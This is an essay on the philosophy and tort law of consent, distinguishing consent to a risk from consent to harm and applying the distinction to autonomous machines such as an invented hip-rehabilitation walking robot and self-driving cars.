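# Consent to Risk and Consent to Harm in the Duties of Autonomous Agents

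## The basic ideas of consent, risk and harm

Consent is a person's permission for conduct that would otherwise breach a duty owed to that person. A surgeon and a mugger may make similar cuts, but the patient's permission accounts for much of the moral and legal difference between the two acts. Lawyers express this idea with the old Latin maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, "a willing person suffers no wrong."

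Consent always covers something in particular, which may be an act, a risk of injury or the injury itself. People who ski or ride in a friend's car accept a risk of injury, but hardly any of them consent to being injured. This difference matters to anyone who relies on another person's consent, including autonomous agents, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without continuous human direction. A walking aid or a self-driving car can endanger people, sometimes with their consent, and working out what that consent allows requires a few ideas from the theory of rights.

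### Rights and the power to release

The usual way to define rights precisely comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry explains it. A has a *claim* that B do something if, and only if, B has a duty to A to do it. The duty may be to refrain from something. For example, everyone has a duty to a child not to abuse them, so the child has a claim against everyone not to be abused. A has a *privilege* to do something if, and only if, A has no duty not to do it. A has a *power* if A can change their own or someone else's claims, duties or privileges.

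Consent is the exercise of a power. A householder has a claim that the neighbour keep out, and the neighbour has the matching duty. The householder says "come in". The claim lapses, the duty goes with it, and the neighbour now has a privilege to enter. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, found something close to sorcery in this, since a mere nod can make a barrier to other people's actions disappear. Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes the best-known line from that essay: "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". (Battery is the civil wrong of intentionally touching someone in a harmful or offensive way without consent.)

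Consent releases another person from a duty. The privilege it gives them is only the absence of that duty, so they may perform the act but don't have to. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a car. If the owner agrees, the traveller may take the car but can still call a taxi instead. A promise, by contrast, puts a new duty on the person who makes it.

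The owner's consent also does not settle whether taking the car is right. The trip might be trivial and leave the owner's family stranded for days. Consent removes the duty owed to the owner, but the other reasons against the trip still apply.

Philosophers disagree about how much consent changes the moral status of an act. Hurd (2024), in *The Normative Force of Consent*, sorts eight accounts. On six of them, consent removes an obligation. On the other two, it only stops the consenting person from complaining later, and the act may still be seriously wrong. Anyone who relies on another person's consent should therefore care which account is correct. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, denies that consent changes what is permissible at all. Reasons for and against an act exist before anyone consents to it, and Hurtig finds it puzzling that a person could add or remove reasons simply by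 consenting. Renzo's modest formulation, on which consent removes one duty and leaves the other reasons alone, makes this somewhat less puzzling, but it does not explain how one person's decision can cancel a reason that binds another. Most writers on consent accept that it can, as does the law.

### Harm, wrong and risk

Simons uses "harm" to mean physical injury, property damage or emotional distress; a fuller list would include lost income. Harming someone is different from wronging them. Cornell (2020) explains in *Competition Wrongs* that a wronged person has standing to complain in their own name, to resent what happened and to demand an apology or compensation. Some acts, such as tax evasion, may be wrong without wronging anyone in particular.

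Hansson (2004) lists several technical meanings of "risk" in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its statistical expectation value. Probability is the useful meaning for questions of consent, so "risk" here means the chance of an injury. Risk imposition is exposing another person to such a chance, whether or not an injury follows.

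Each of the three can occur alone:

- Harm alone: a restaurant lives off the guests of the hotel next door, and the hotel closes. The owner of the restaurant is certain to lose money, so chance does not come into it, and the hotelier has wronged nobody by shutting up shop.
- Wrong alone: a man lets himself into a stranger's empty house, takes a nap in the bed and leaves everything as he found it. The stranger never learns of it and was never in danger. It was still the stranger's house.
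- Risk alone: a careful driver passes a pedestrian, who gets home unhurt. There was some tiny chance of a collision.

The driver's innocence is the most debatable of these verdicts, because one might think that people have a right against every chance of harm. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) takes up the standard objection that such a right would forbid all ordinary activities. Still, people object to danger before anyone is hurt. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, recall that in December 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were attacking Google's self-driving cars with rocks and knives, partly out of fear that the trials had made their streets unsafe.

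Many theorists also hold that every wrong violates some right of the victim. Cornell disagrees, and gives the counterexample of a Florida estate agent who followed a rival's customers and talked them into cancelling their contracts. The rival had a real grievance, although federal law entitled those customers to cancel within three days. Cornell may well be correct about commerce. Bodily injury is less disputed, since nearly everyone agrees that people have a right against it, and consent to physical contact waives that right.

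### What makes consent valid

Agreement from a toddler, or from someone held at gunpoint, does not release anyone from a duty. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, gives the familiar requirements that the person be informed, free and competent. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, count five widely agreed conditions, because they split information into disclosure and understanding and add a token of consent, which is some sign that the person has consented.

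Competence is the ability to make the decision in question. A model widely used in American medicine requires four abilities: to communicate a choice, to understand the relevant information, to appreciate one's situation and the consequences of each option, and to reason about the options. Bromwich and Millum think this is too strict for small decisions. They describe Medhi, a long-standing blood donor with moderate dementia, who wants to give blood again but cannot keep in mind how a blood donation differs from a plasma donation. Under the four-abilities model, he cannot consent to giving blood, which seems absurd, or to a risky early-stage drug trial, which seems correct. To solve this, they separate two things that competent people have. The power to consent requires only a capacity to value things. The claim that others not override one's choices for one's own good requires more, namely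 the capacity to be responsible for those choices. Medhi can therefore permit something while his carers still have a duty to check that it is good for him.

The information requirement is harder to meet in practice. Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that a competent volunteer must also understand, and telling people things does not ensure that they understand them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry, many research participants fail to grasp statistical information about risks, even in plain language, and tend to overestimate the benefits of taking part. Some philosophers reply that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, since otherwise patients could invalidate their consent by ignoring a clear explanation. Courts and ethicists also disagree about whether to disclose what professionals conventionally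 mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know. The last standard is the most respectful but by far the hardest to apply to a stranger.

Consent is not free if it results from coercion, undue influence or exploitation, and Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, adds unfair bargaining advantage. Free consent can still be reluctant. In one of Simons's examples, a host invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of duty, hoping he will refuse. The acquaintance comes and is as dull as the host feared, but he is not trespassing. Even informed, free and competent consent may fail because of what the person agrees to, such as becoming a slave.

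### A state of mind or a communication

Scholars disagree about whether a person who is willing but has told nobody has consented. Alexander (2014) argues in *The Ontology of Consent* that they have, because consent is the mental state of waiving one's objection to an act, and words or gestures are only evidence of it. Hurtig attributes the opposing view to the philosopher John Kleinig, that willingness changes nothing between two people until one of them communicates it.

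Hurtig argues against Kleinig with the case of a friend who writes to ask for a bed in two weeks' time. The host writes back on Monday that the friend is welcome, and the friend reads the reply on Wednesday. Surely the host consented on Monday. This is a good argument against the view that consent must reach its recipient, but it doesn't rule out the weaker view that the host must at least try to communicate it, since posting a letter is trying. Hurtig's other case, which challenges the weaker view too, is a paralysed but fully lucid patient who is willing to have an operation and has no means of telling the surgeon.

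The philosopher Victor Tadros defends the weaker view. On Renzo's account of his argument, a duty removes an option from someone's deliberation. To consent is to intend to restore that option, and nobody can intend that without trying to let the other person know. Renzo answers with the case of a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car. The father cannot reach his son and does not want him to become a thief, so he silently permits it. If his silent permission counts as consent, then consent does not require an attempt to influence anybody's deliberation. Renzo admits that intuitions about the father will vary, and relies more on the idea that people value control over whether others wrong them.

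Renzo holds that both sides overlook the role of the person who receives the consent. On this view, full consent requires both that one person be willing and that the other be sensitive to that willingness when acting. If the person acting neither knows nor cares whether the other is willing, the consent is defective. It still removes the central wrong, but something remains, perhaps a duty to apologise, explain or make amends.

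On Simons's reading, American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, mostly treats consent as a state of mind rather than an outward expression. Simons imagines Harry, an escape artist, who announces that anyone may punch him in the stomach at a certain time and place. Penn, a jealous magician who has not heard the announcement, comes by at that time and punches him. Penn is culpable and might even be guilty of a criminal attempt, but he has not committed battery, because Harry was willing. The rule for medical treatment is stricter and seems to require some outward expression, even if the patient only fails to protest as the syringe approaches. Simons also worries that if unexpressed willingness were enough, doctors would have less incentive to obtain proper consent.

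The dispute over whether consent lies wholly in the mind has limited bearing on decisions about how to act. Nobody can directly observe another person's willingness, so even people who think it does need signs of consent before they act, whether words, behaviour or something less direct. A robot's designers likewise cannot rely on the kind of luck Penn had.

### Whether a machine can have duties

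Consent releases someone from a duty, so there must be someone who had the duty. A robot is a doubtful candidate. On the mainstream view of moral agency, having duties takes the ability to recognise other people's rights and to act accordingly. Animals and small children lack it. So do self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which select their actions without grasping why an injury matters, and which have no rights in any conventional sense either. (The argument concerns machines with one narrow task. It does not settle what to say of more general systems.)

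If violating a right means breaching a duty, and an autonomous car has no duties, then a pedestrian it runs down has apparently suffered no rights violation. One could accept this and class the accident with lightning strikes and shark attacks, but that conclusion is hard to believe, since the pedestrian had a right not to be hit. One could instead deny that violating a right requires breaching a duty, as the philosopher Judith Thomson did, but then falling boulders seem to violate rights too. Or engineers could make the car behave as though it had duties, which would give pedestrians most of what they want but would not make the car an agent that respects anyone.

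A more workable reading places the duties on the people who design, build and deploy the machine. "The robot must not trip patients" is then shorthand for what those people owe patients, and the robot has no duties of its own. This leaves a gap when a machine acts so independently that no human failing led to an injury. Duties to compensate can fill part of the gap, since they may arise from causing the injury or profiting from the machine, even if no one is to blame.

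Whether the duties lie with a robot or with people also affects whom a consenting person releases from them. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a woman who lets one visitor into her home. She has not admitted anyone else, or allowed the visitor to kiss her. If the duties lie with people, a patient who says yes to a robot is releasing a hospital and a manufacturer, and she may not have had either in mind.

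### An invented example: Ana and the walking robot

Ana, an invented patient recovering from a hip operation, hears that about 1 session in 200 with a walking robot ends in a fall, and she agrees to practise with it. She is competent and nobody has pressured her. The chance of a fall is about 0.5 per cent in any one session. Over twenty sessions, if they are independent, the chance of at least one fall would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or roughly 9.5 per cent.

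Four things may happen:

- (a) Ana falls despite good care.
- (b) Ana falls because the robot was careless.
- (c) The robot trips Ana on purpose, to train her balance.
- (d) The robot grabs Ana to stop a fall, with no time to ask, and bruises her.

Ana agreed to walking practice, knowing how often it ends in a fall. Nobody had mentioned tripping or grabbing.

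## Why accepting a danger is not agreeing to be injured

Ana agreed to practise with the walking robot knowing that about 1 session in 200 ends in a fall. Accepting that risk did not mean agreeing to fall. If she does fall, she can hardly complain that nobody warned her, but anyone who thinks she literally signed up for the fall will think they have more permission than they do.

Someone who treats accepting a danger as agreeing to be injured is mistaken about what the consent covers. A person can consent to an act and its risk of injury without consenting to the injury itself.

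### What an arm-wrestler agrees to

Simons isolates the problem with a case in which P agrees to arm-wrestle with D. During the match D grabs P's arm and bends it, and P gets hurt. D has not wronged P and owes no damages for the grabbing or the injury. P's consent can be described in two ways. On an act-and-harm description, P consented to the grabbing and bending and to the harm. On an act-and-risk description, P consented to the same acts and to a risk of harm, which is legally enough to stop P recovering for the harm.

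D wins in court whether P is described as consenting to the act and its risk or to the act and the harm. Simons thinks the act-and-risk description is more accurate in most circumstances, though he says so only briefly and leaves the wider question aside. If D had asked beforehand for permission to sprain P's elbow, P would have refused. The act-and-harm description also has P agreeing to a sprain, a torn ligament and a broken arm, because a match might cause any of them, even though most matches cause no injury. Most seriously, it would allow D to injure P on purpose, which no ordinary arm-wrestler agrees to.

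*A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* (Simons, 2026) again treats the intrusive conduct as what a person consents to. Consent to that conduct removes the wrong and therefore the liability.

A "genuine masochist", as Simons puts it, may be willing to accept a 100 per cent risk of harm, and in that exceptional case the act-and-harm description is correct. The exception also covers people who are not masochists. A living kidney donor agrees to lose the kidney and to have a scar, knowing that both are certain. She also accepts a small chance of infection, which she hopes to avoid. By signing, she therefore both consents to harm (the scar) and accepts a risk (the infection), and the surgeon needs to distinguish the two.

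### Posner's lottery ticket

Not everyone accepts the distinction. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, Posner (1980) treats accepting a fair risk as consenting to the loss if it comes. He was defending the idea that judges should favour rules that make society richer overall, and he argued that the people who lose under such rules have consented to their losses. On his view, if you buy a lottery ticket and lose, you have consented to the loss as long as nobody defrauded or forced you. He thought the same of an entrepreneur whose rival invents a better product. The returns to running a business include a premium for the risk of such losses, so the entrepreneur has been compensated in advance.

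The lottery is an attractive example because the loser's position is clear. *The Assumption of Risk Argument* (Katz, 1990) begins with the same example. If you buy a ticket and lose, you are sorry, but you would not think of complaining. Katz asks why people who have taken other sorts of risk feel entitled to complain.

Ronald Dworkin replied to Posner in the same volume of the same journal. Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, which he later reprinted in his book *A Matter of Principle* (1985), insisted that consenting to the risk of a loss is different from consenting to the loss. (Much of his quarrel was with Posner's further step, from risks that people accept to risks that they would have accepted.)

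Posner may well be right about the lottery, but for a reason that does not apply to injuries. The buyer agrees to pay for the ticket, and that payment is certain. The draw decides only who gets a prize, which the buyer never owned, so the loser consented to the only loss there is. Ana does not agree to any certain loss when she takes hold of the robot. Her wrist is uninjured, and she expects it to stay that way.

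The entrepreneur looks more like Ana, since the loss comes later and by bad luck, but consent does not explain why the entrepreneur has no complaint. Suppose a baker who has never thought about competition goes out of business when a better baker opens across the road. She accepted no risk, because none occurred to her, yet she has no more complaint against her rival than the restaurant owner had against the hotelier. Since she is in the same position as someone who knowingly accepted the risk, acceptance cannot be what removes the complaint.

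Danger money is evidently payment for running a risk rather than advance payment for an injury. Suppose a steeplejack, who climbs church towers for a living, gets an extra £5,000 a year because the work is dangerous. He keeps the money in the years when he does not fall, and his employer has no right to demand a fall in return for it.

Posner's defenders could reply that "consented to the loss" is just shorthand for "has no complaint about the loss", in which case he and Dworkin disagree less than they seem to. But it is bad shorthand, because consenting to a loss gives someone permission to cause it, and most other reasons for having no complaint do not.

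### Walkers, burglars and forgotten money

Philosophers have mostly drawn the distinction with everyday examples, which they devised for arguments about war and abortion.

In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan gives the example of someone who walks home at night through a dangerous district, knowing that there are muggers about and accepting the risk of meeting one. The walker has not consented to being mugged, and a mugger who attacks violates the walker's rights just as much as if the street had been safe. McMahan uses the example to argue against the view that soldiers, by enlisting, permit the enemy to attack them, much as boxers permit each other's punches. Soldiers know that the enemy might attack, he argues, but they do not give permission by knowing this, any more than the walker does.

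McMahan is surely right about the walker, but the example proves a little less about the difference between risk and harm than it might seem to. The walker gave the mugger no permission at all, not even to impose a *risk* of robbery, whereas P did permit D to do something risky. A defender of the boxing view can also accept everything McMahan says about muggers and still deny that soldiers are like the walker, because soldiers put on uniforms in a practice with rules that both sides know, and muggers and pedestrians have no such practice.

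Simons offers a useful way to distinguish the walker from people who embrace a danger. In another article, *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, he argues that the claims most plausibly barred are those of victims who "fully prefer" the risk and those who insist on a relationship with the injurer. Roughly, you fully prefer a risk if you would choose it even over the safer option that the other person ought to have given you. Some white-water rafters meet this test because they would turn down a calm river, but the walker doesn't, because the walker would gladly take a street without muggers.

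Judith Thomson gives an older example in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). A woman opens a window because the room is stuffy, and a burglar climbs in. Thomson writes that it would be absurd to say he can now stay because she opened the window voluntarily, knowing that burglars exist. It would be even more absurd if she had put bars on the windows and he got in through a defect in them. Thomson was arguing against the claim that a woman who has sex, knowing she may become pregnant, has thereby given the foetus a right to use her body.

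So you can voluntarily cause something, foresee that it may happen and even be partly responsible for it without having permitted it. The householder's insurer may refuse to pay because she left the window open, but the man who climbed in is still a burglar. Readers may be reacting to the burglar's obvious villainy, so Thomson added an innocent person who blunders or falls in through the window. He has no right to stay either, although the householder should not throw him out into a blizzard. Some of Thomson's critics would say that if the householder's own conduct had put him in need of shelter, she would owe it to him. They may be right, but that duty would arise from what she did to him, and she still would not have consented to his being there.

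David Boonin's example, from a 2003 book with the same title as Thomson's article, is the most useful of the three here because nobody in it does anything wrong. Two diners each walk out of a restaurant leaving money on the table. One put it there for the waiter. The other took a thick wad of notes out of his pocket because it was uncomfortable to sit on, knowing that he might forget it, and then did. Both men put the money on the table voluntarily, but only the first agreed that the waiter should have it. Boonin concludes that voluntarily bringing about a state of affairs is different from voluntarily doing something that you foresee may lead to it, and he associates consent with the former.

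The difficulty with this example is that the two tables look identical to the waiter. A waiter who pockets the forgotten notes reasonably takes them for a very generous tip, so he has apparent consent and is not to blame, though he should return the money if the diner comes back for it. His mistake is reasonable because tipping is a convention, but no comparable convention treats walking with a robot as permission for it to drop you. The waiter's mistake can also be reversed, unlike a broken hip.

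### Why there is still no complaint

These examples support Dworkin, but they make Katz's question harder to answer. If the injured arm-wrestler never agreed to the injury, why can't he complain about it?

On Simons's view, consent to an act and its risk can bar a complaint about the harm even though nobody agreed to the harm. D wrongs P only by breaching a duty to P. Before the match, D had a duty not to grab P's arm and bend it, but P released D from that duty. If D did nothing else, D injured P without breaching a duty. Dorfman (2014), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, uses the old legal phrase *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal wrong, for such cases. For example, a traveller who seeks out and eats the authentic cooking of a distant country cannot complain of the resulting stomach trouble. Dorfman argues that harms of this kind come about through the harmed person's own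 freedom and so do not disrespect it.

(Another of Dorfman's examples is less convincing. He thinks that a citizen who votes for a talented but unreliable politician cannot complain about the unjust immigration policy that follows. Most voters would be surprised to hear it.)

By agreeing to wrestle, P gave up the claim that D avoid breaking P's arm by refusing the match. P kept the claim that D avoid it in all the other ways that are reasonable in a match, such as warming up, using a sensible grip, and letting go when P cries out. So D breaches nothing if the arm breaks in an ordinary, decently conducted match, but does breach P's claim if D hears the cry and keeps pushing. This answers a serious objection, which is that P had one claim against being grabbed and another against having a broken arm, and gave up only the first, so that the broken arm would itself be D's breach.

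This also explains why it matters whether P consented to the harm or only to its risk, even though D wins the ordinary case either way. If P had consented to the broken arm, P's rights would have given D no reason to let go.

Another objection to accepted danger as a legal defence, as Dorfman reports it, is that choosing to be exposed to a risk is not the same as agreeing to excuse the person who creates it. On this view, P agreed to the match but never agreed not to sue. Simons has an answer, although he devised it for consent to deliberate contact. He imagines a football player or wrestler who wrongly believes that he can sue over any injury from normal physical contact unless he has signed a written release. He has signed nothing, so he plays in the sincere belief that he has kept his right to damages. A court would still find that he had consented to the contact, and his claim would fail.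 People who give permission need only be willing to permit the conduct, and they need not know or intend its legal effects.

That seems right for the player, whose claim fails because he permitted the tackle. It is much less clear that it would help someone who permitted one thing and suffered another, such as a player whose opponent bit him. The critics have a point when the injurer went beyond what the victim allowed, and courts have struggled with those cases in negligence law.

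Dorfman thinks the critics' objection is misplaced or at least overblown, and would base the defence on choice instead of consent. The defence would then depend on the victim having chosen to encounter a known danger, even if the choice was one-sided and the victim never made any agreement with the injurer. In his view, someone who assumes a risk owns it. This is too strong as a general principle, because McMahan's walker also chose to encounter a known danger, and she does not own the mugging. Dorfman avoids the problem by confining his account to negligence, where the injurer was careless and not malicious. But a moral principle that needs this restriction can't rest on choice alone, and must also take into account what the other person was doing.

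Simons (2013), in *Exploring the Relationship between Consent, Assumption of Risk, and Victim Negligence*, holds that consent and accepted danger share a common core, and that courts rely on consent more often because the typical facts differ. In a typical consent case, both people benefit from the interaction, or the person acting justifiably relies on the other's agreement. These features are often missing when people merely accept a danger. Arm-wrestling has both, since D took part only because P agreed and both wanted a match. The mugger, however, did not rely on the walker's agreement to anything, and only he benefited.

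### From 1 per cent to 99 per cent

Suppose P has brittle bones, and his chance of breaking an arm in a match is 1 per cent, then 10, then 50, then 99. Each time, he knows the figure and agrees to play. At 1 per cent he has plainly accepted a risk, but at 100 per cent he would have agreed to a broken arm. At what probability does accepting the risk become agreeing to the injury?

Any probability threshold short of certainty for when accepting a danger becomes agreeing to be injured looks arbitrary. One candidate is the point at which injury becomes more likely than not, but P's state of mind does not seem to change at 51 per cent. At any probability below 100 per cent he can hope that the arm will hold, even if at 99 per cent that is unlikely.

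A worse problem is that consent to harm and a high probability of harm can each occur without the other. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient awaiting abdominal surgery that there is a 2 per cent chance of finding his spleen diseased, and asks to remove it if so. The patient agrees. Another patient has a healthy spleen and agrees to an operation that carries a 2 per cent chance of damaging it beyond repair. Both men face the same chance of losing their spleen, but the first consented to its removal, on a condition that will probably not arise, while the second accepted a risk and expects the surgeon to try to prevent the damage.

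The Freedom Riders, who rode interstate buses through the American South to challenge segregation, are an example of the opposite combination. When student volunteers left Nashville to continue the rides in May 1961, mobs in Alabama had just beaten the previous riders, and several of the students made wills before they went. They must have thought violence very likely. They did not consent to it, and it would be grotesque to tell them that they had because it was likely enough. That would be true even if they had been certain of it. Certainty matters in P's case only because the broken arm would come from the act that P permits, whereas the riders had not permitted the mob to do anything.

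Using the actor's intention to separate consent to harm from acceptance of risk also has problems. On this proposal, P consents to harm when he agrees to something that D will do in order to injure him, and merely accepts a risk when the injury would be a side effect. This separates boxers from arm-wrestlers well enough, and it explains why D may not aim for the injury however likely it already is. But it has trouble with certain side effects. A kidney donor agrees to a scar even though the surgeon does not want to leave one and would happily avoid it. American tort law deals with such cases by counting a result as intended if the actor is substantially certain that it will follow, which in effect brings back a probability threshold, set close to certainty. A more basic worry is that what P agreed to cannot depend on a plan he knows nothing about. If D secretly means to break P's arm, D is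 acting outside P's permission, and P has not unknowingly agreed to a broken arm.

The remaining proposal is based on who controls the outcome. A figure of 90 per cent may describe a process that nobody can steer once it has begun, such as a brittle bone snapping under load, or it may be a forecast of what somebody will choose to do. The person making that choice cannot treat the forecast as permission. A mugger who robs nine passers-by out of ten has no better excuse than one who robs one in ten, though the walker has had a clearer warning. This proposal gives the right answer for the walker, the householder and the Freedom Riders, but we cannot tell from control alone what anyone agreed to. A surgeon has complete control over whether to remove a diseased spleen, and has consent to do it. We can tell from control who needs permission for a further decision. If D can still let go, P's acceptance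 of a dangerous match does not settle whether D may hold on.

None of the three proposals, then, gives the point at which accepting a risk becomes consenting to harm. There is probably no such point below a 100 per cent chance of injury, unless the person has agreed to the injury itself, as the man with the suspect spleen did. What P gives up still grows gradually as the risk rises, even though it counts as consent to harm only at 100 per cent. When P agrees to a match, he keeps a claim that D avoid the injury by every reasonable means other than refusing to wrestle. At 1 per cent, that claim matters a great deal, because there is nearly always a good outcome for D to protect. At 99 per cent, it protects only one chance in a hundred. At 100 per cent, it protects nothing, so if P permitted the match but not the injury, he would be permitting nothing.

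Simons's exception could also be read as a test of attitude. Perhaps someone who would go ahead even if injury were certain has already accepted the loss of the arm, whatever the real odds. That may help explain the person's motives, but it does not establish consent. A man who would accept an elbow injury for a million pounds does not consent to one by agreeing to a friendly match. Simons prefers to treat actual consent as something like a decision to permit, and he warns that if hypothetical agreement were enough, people who are asleep or unconscious would count as consenting.

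Probability still matters a good deal in practice. A person who agrees to a 99 per cent chance of a broken arm has probably either misunderstood the figure or wants something badly enough to have an arm broken for it, and the other party ought to find out which. D will break the person's arm in 99 out of 100 such matches, so it would be reckless for D to go ahead on a "yes" that mentioned only wrestling.

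### Two hundred sessions

Small risks can also become large when repeated. Over twenty independent sessions, Ana's chance of at least one fall was about 9.5 per cent. Over 200, it would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. (Any risk of 1 in *n*, repeated independently *n* times, gives about the same result when *n* is large, because (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ approaches 1/e.) Patients with Ana's risk would average one fall each over 200 sessions, but about 37 per cent would have none, another 37 per cent would have one, and 26 per cent would have two or more.

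| Number of sessions | Chance of at least one fall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 139 | 50% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 598 | 95% |
| 919 | 99% |

Ana never agreed to fall, and the table makes the threshold view look especially odd. Before each session, she accepts a risk of half a per cent. If acceptance turned into consent to harm once her cumulative risk reached 50 per cent, she would have consented to a fall at about her 139th session, though she said and thought the same things as at her first. If she has not fallen by then, the risk in that session is still only half a per cent.

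It does matter how the hospital asks her. If it asks before each session, she is deciding about a risk of 1 in 200. If it asks her at the start to commit to a course of 200, she is deciding about a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once, and someone should tell her so. Most people would not work that out from "1 in 200", and some who would accept one session would hesitate over the course. Even so, someone who accepts the 63 per cent with full understanding has accepted a larger risk and has not agreed to a fall.

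The 63 per cent figure is also correct only if every patient has the same risk in every session, which is unlikely. Suppose that half of all patients never fall and the other half fall in 1 session out of 100. The average is still 1 in 200, but over 200 sessions about 87 per cent of the second half would fall at least once, which is only about 43 per cent of all patients. If the hospital can find out which half Ana belongs to, it would do better to tell her the risk for that half than the average.

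A hospital that runs 10,000 sessions should expect about 50 falls, and it can be practically certain that there will be some. Each patient, however, accepted only a small chance of falling. None of them agreed to be one of the 50, so the patients did not between them agree to 50 falls. Each can therefore still insist that the hospital take reasonable steps to bring the number below 50.

### Ana falls despite good care

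In case (a) the robot works as it should, the staff do their jobs properly, and Ana falls anyway. She has been harmed, but nobody has wronged her. She had released the hospital and the manufacturer from any duty to protect her by withholding the practice, and they met their remaining duty to take good care. Posner, Dworkin and Simons could all accept that she has no complaint about the fall, but Posner would have to say, wrongly, that she consented to it.

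The verdict depends on the facts being as described. If the figure of 1 in 200 came from trials on healthy volunteers, and the manufacturer knew that hip patients fall in 1 session out of 20, then Ana accepted a much smaller risk than the one she ran, and she has a grievance even if the robot performed perfectly. She also has a grievance if she falls in a way nobody had led her to expect, such as down a flight of stairs when she had agreed to practise in a corridor.

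The verdict also does not settle everything that should happen next. Somebody should help Ana up and treat her injuries, and the staff may rightly say they are sorry it happened. Who pays for the treatment is a separate question, because a hospital can promise to cover such injuries without having wronged anyone, and Ana did not waive such a promise by agreeing to walk. She can also refuse the next session with the robot.

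## When exposing a person to danger needs consent

Ana consented to the walking robot, but a visitor who squeezes past them in the corridor did not, and the robot might stumble into him too. If exposing him to that risk is enough to wrong him, the hospital needs his permission or a good reason to proceed without it. Otherwise, he has no complaint unless the robot hits him.

### A sleeper and a revolver

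Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a case that separates exposure to danger from its usual effects. While Target is asleep, her housemate, Shooter, plays a round of Russian roulette, pointing a revolver at her with one bullet in its six chambers and pulling the trigger. No bullet fires, and Shooter never plays again. Target has survived a 1 in 6 chance of death. If Shooter confesses over breakfast, Target may be terrified, buy a lock or move out. Bowen sets these harms aside because they come later and might never happen.

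Almost everyone would agree that Shooter acted wrongly, but they disagree about why. Calling the risk itself a harm would be convenient because it would explain why the state may stop Shooter, why Target's right is weighty, and why a third person may use force to protect her.

Bowen rejects this answer. On the standard account, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, and Target wakes up as well off as she would have been if Shooter had not pulled the trigger. One could reply that Target surely did not want anyone to do this to her, and that frustrating a person's desires makes her life go worse. Critics object that people often want what is bad for them. But if we count only what Target would want if she were fully informed, the risk disappears, because she would know that the chamber was empty. Bowen thinks one can escape this dilemma by counting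 what Target would want if she knew the facts as they stood before the trigger was pulled, but not the outcome. Even so, Bowen concludes that risk is harmful only in a small range of cases, if ever, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere.

In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani (2017) defends the opposite view for risks that a person imposes without consent and in order to injure. In one example, a daughter takes aim at her mother from a distance and gives up only because a car blocks her view. Placani holds that the daughter has already harmed her mother as well as wronged her. Placani argues that people have an interest in dignity, that is, in being treated as moral equals, and that making someone a target damages that interest at once.

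Heidi Hurd argues that calling a risk of wrong a wrong is circular, because it defines the wrong by reference to itself. Placani replies that there are two harms, the aiming of the gun and the death, and that the first can happen without the second. But then a murdered mother would seem to suffer both, plus a further harm for every moment of danger before her death. Placani answers that the final harm absorbs the earlier ones, as a plant includes the seed it grew from. This answer is not fully convincing, because if the insult to the mother's dignity is a separate harm, it is hard to see why it should disappear when the bullet hits her.

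The other opponent, Stephen Perry, distinguishes core interests, such as life and health, from second-order interests in not being at risk of losing them. In his view, only damage to a core interest is harm. Placani fairly objects that Perry's own list of core interests includes dignity.

But Shooter is not like the daughter, because Shooter wanted a thrill and did not want Target to die. Placani draws this distinction with Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make it more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. Placani's main argument does not cover people like Martin, although Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks can also damage dignity. One could extend the argument to Shooter, who used Target's life for a thrill. It is much harder to extend it to a hospital that exposes a visitor in its corridor to risk while trying to help patients walk.

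John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead. He argues that imposing a risk is like laying traps around someone, because it removes safe options whether or not the person notices. If a bullet whizzes past your head, for example, one step to the left would have killed you. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, found his account of how risk reduces autonomy inadequate. Placani objects with the case of a gunman who fires at a woman in a coma. She had no options to lose, yet the shot surely matters. Target, who is fast asleep, is in much the same position. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds the case of a toxin that sickens only the 25 per cent of adults with some unknown susceptibility. Exposing the other 75 per cent removes none of their safe options, since the toxin cannot hurt them.

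Steigleder's own explanation is simpler. Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table. On a whim, Smith points it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so Jones was never in danger. Smith still should not have done it, because neither of them knew the pistol was empty, and people have to act on what they can reasonably know. If others have a duty not to injure you, they cannot be free to risk injuring you for no good reason. Steigleder concludes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm "without sufficient reasons".

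This is the best account of the sleeper case. Shooter endangered Target for fun, which is not a sufficient reason. This explanation applies even if Target was no worse off, Shooter had no malice, and Target was asleep and unable to enjoy her options. It also gives consent a definite role. If Target had knowingly agreed to the game, she could not have complained that Shooter lacked a reason to expose her to danger, though we might still criticize them both on other grounds.

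### If every small risk needed consent

A drive to the shops exposes perhaps a few hundred strangers to a tiny chance of injury. The driver cannot ask them all, and if they had a strict right against exposure, a single refusal would rule out the trip. This paralysis problem also arises with cooking in a block of flats or going to work with a cold. Steigleder responds by pairing the right against risk with a right to impose some risk on others, within limits. Whether a risky act needs consent then depends on where those limits are.

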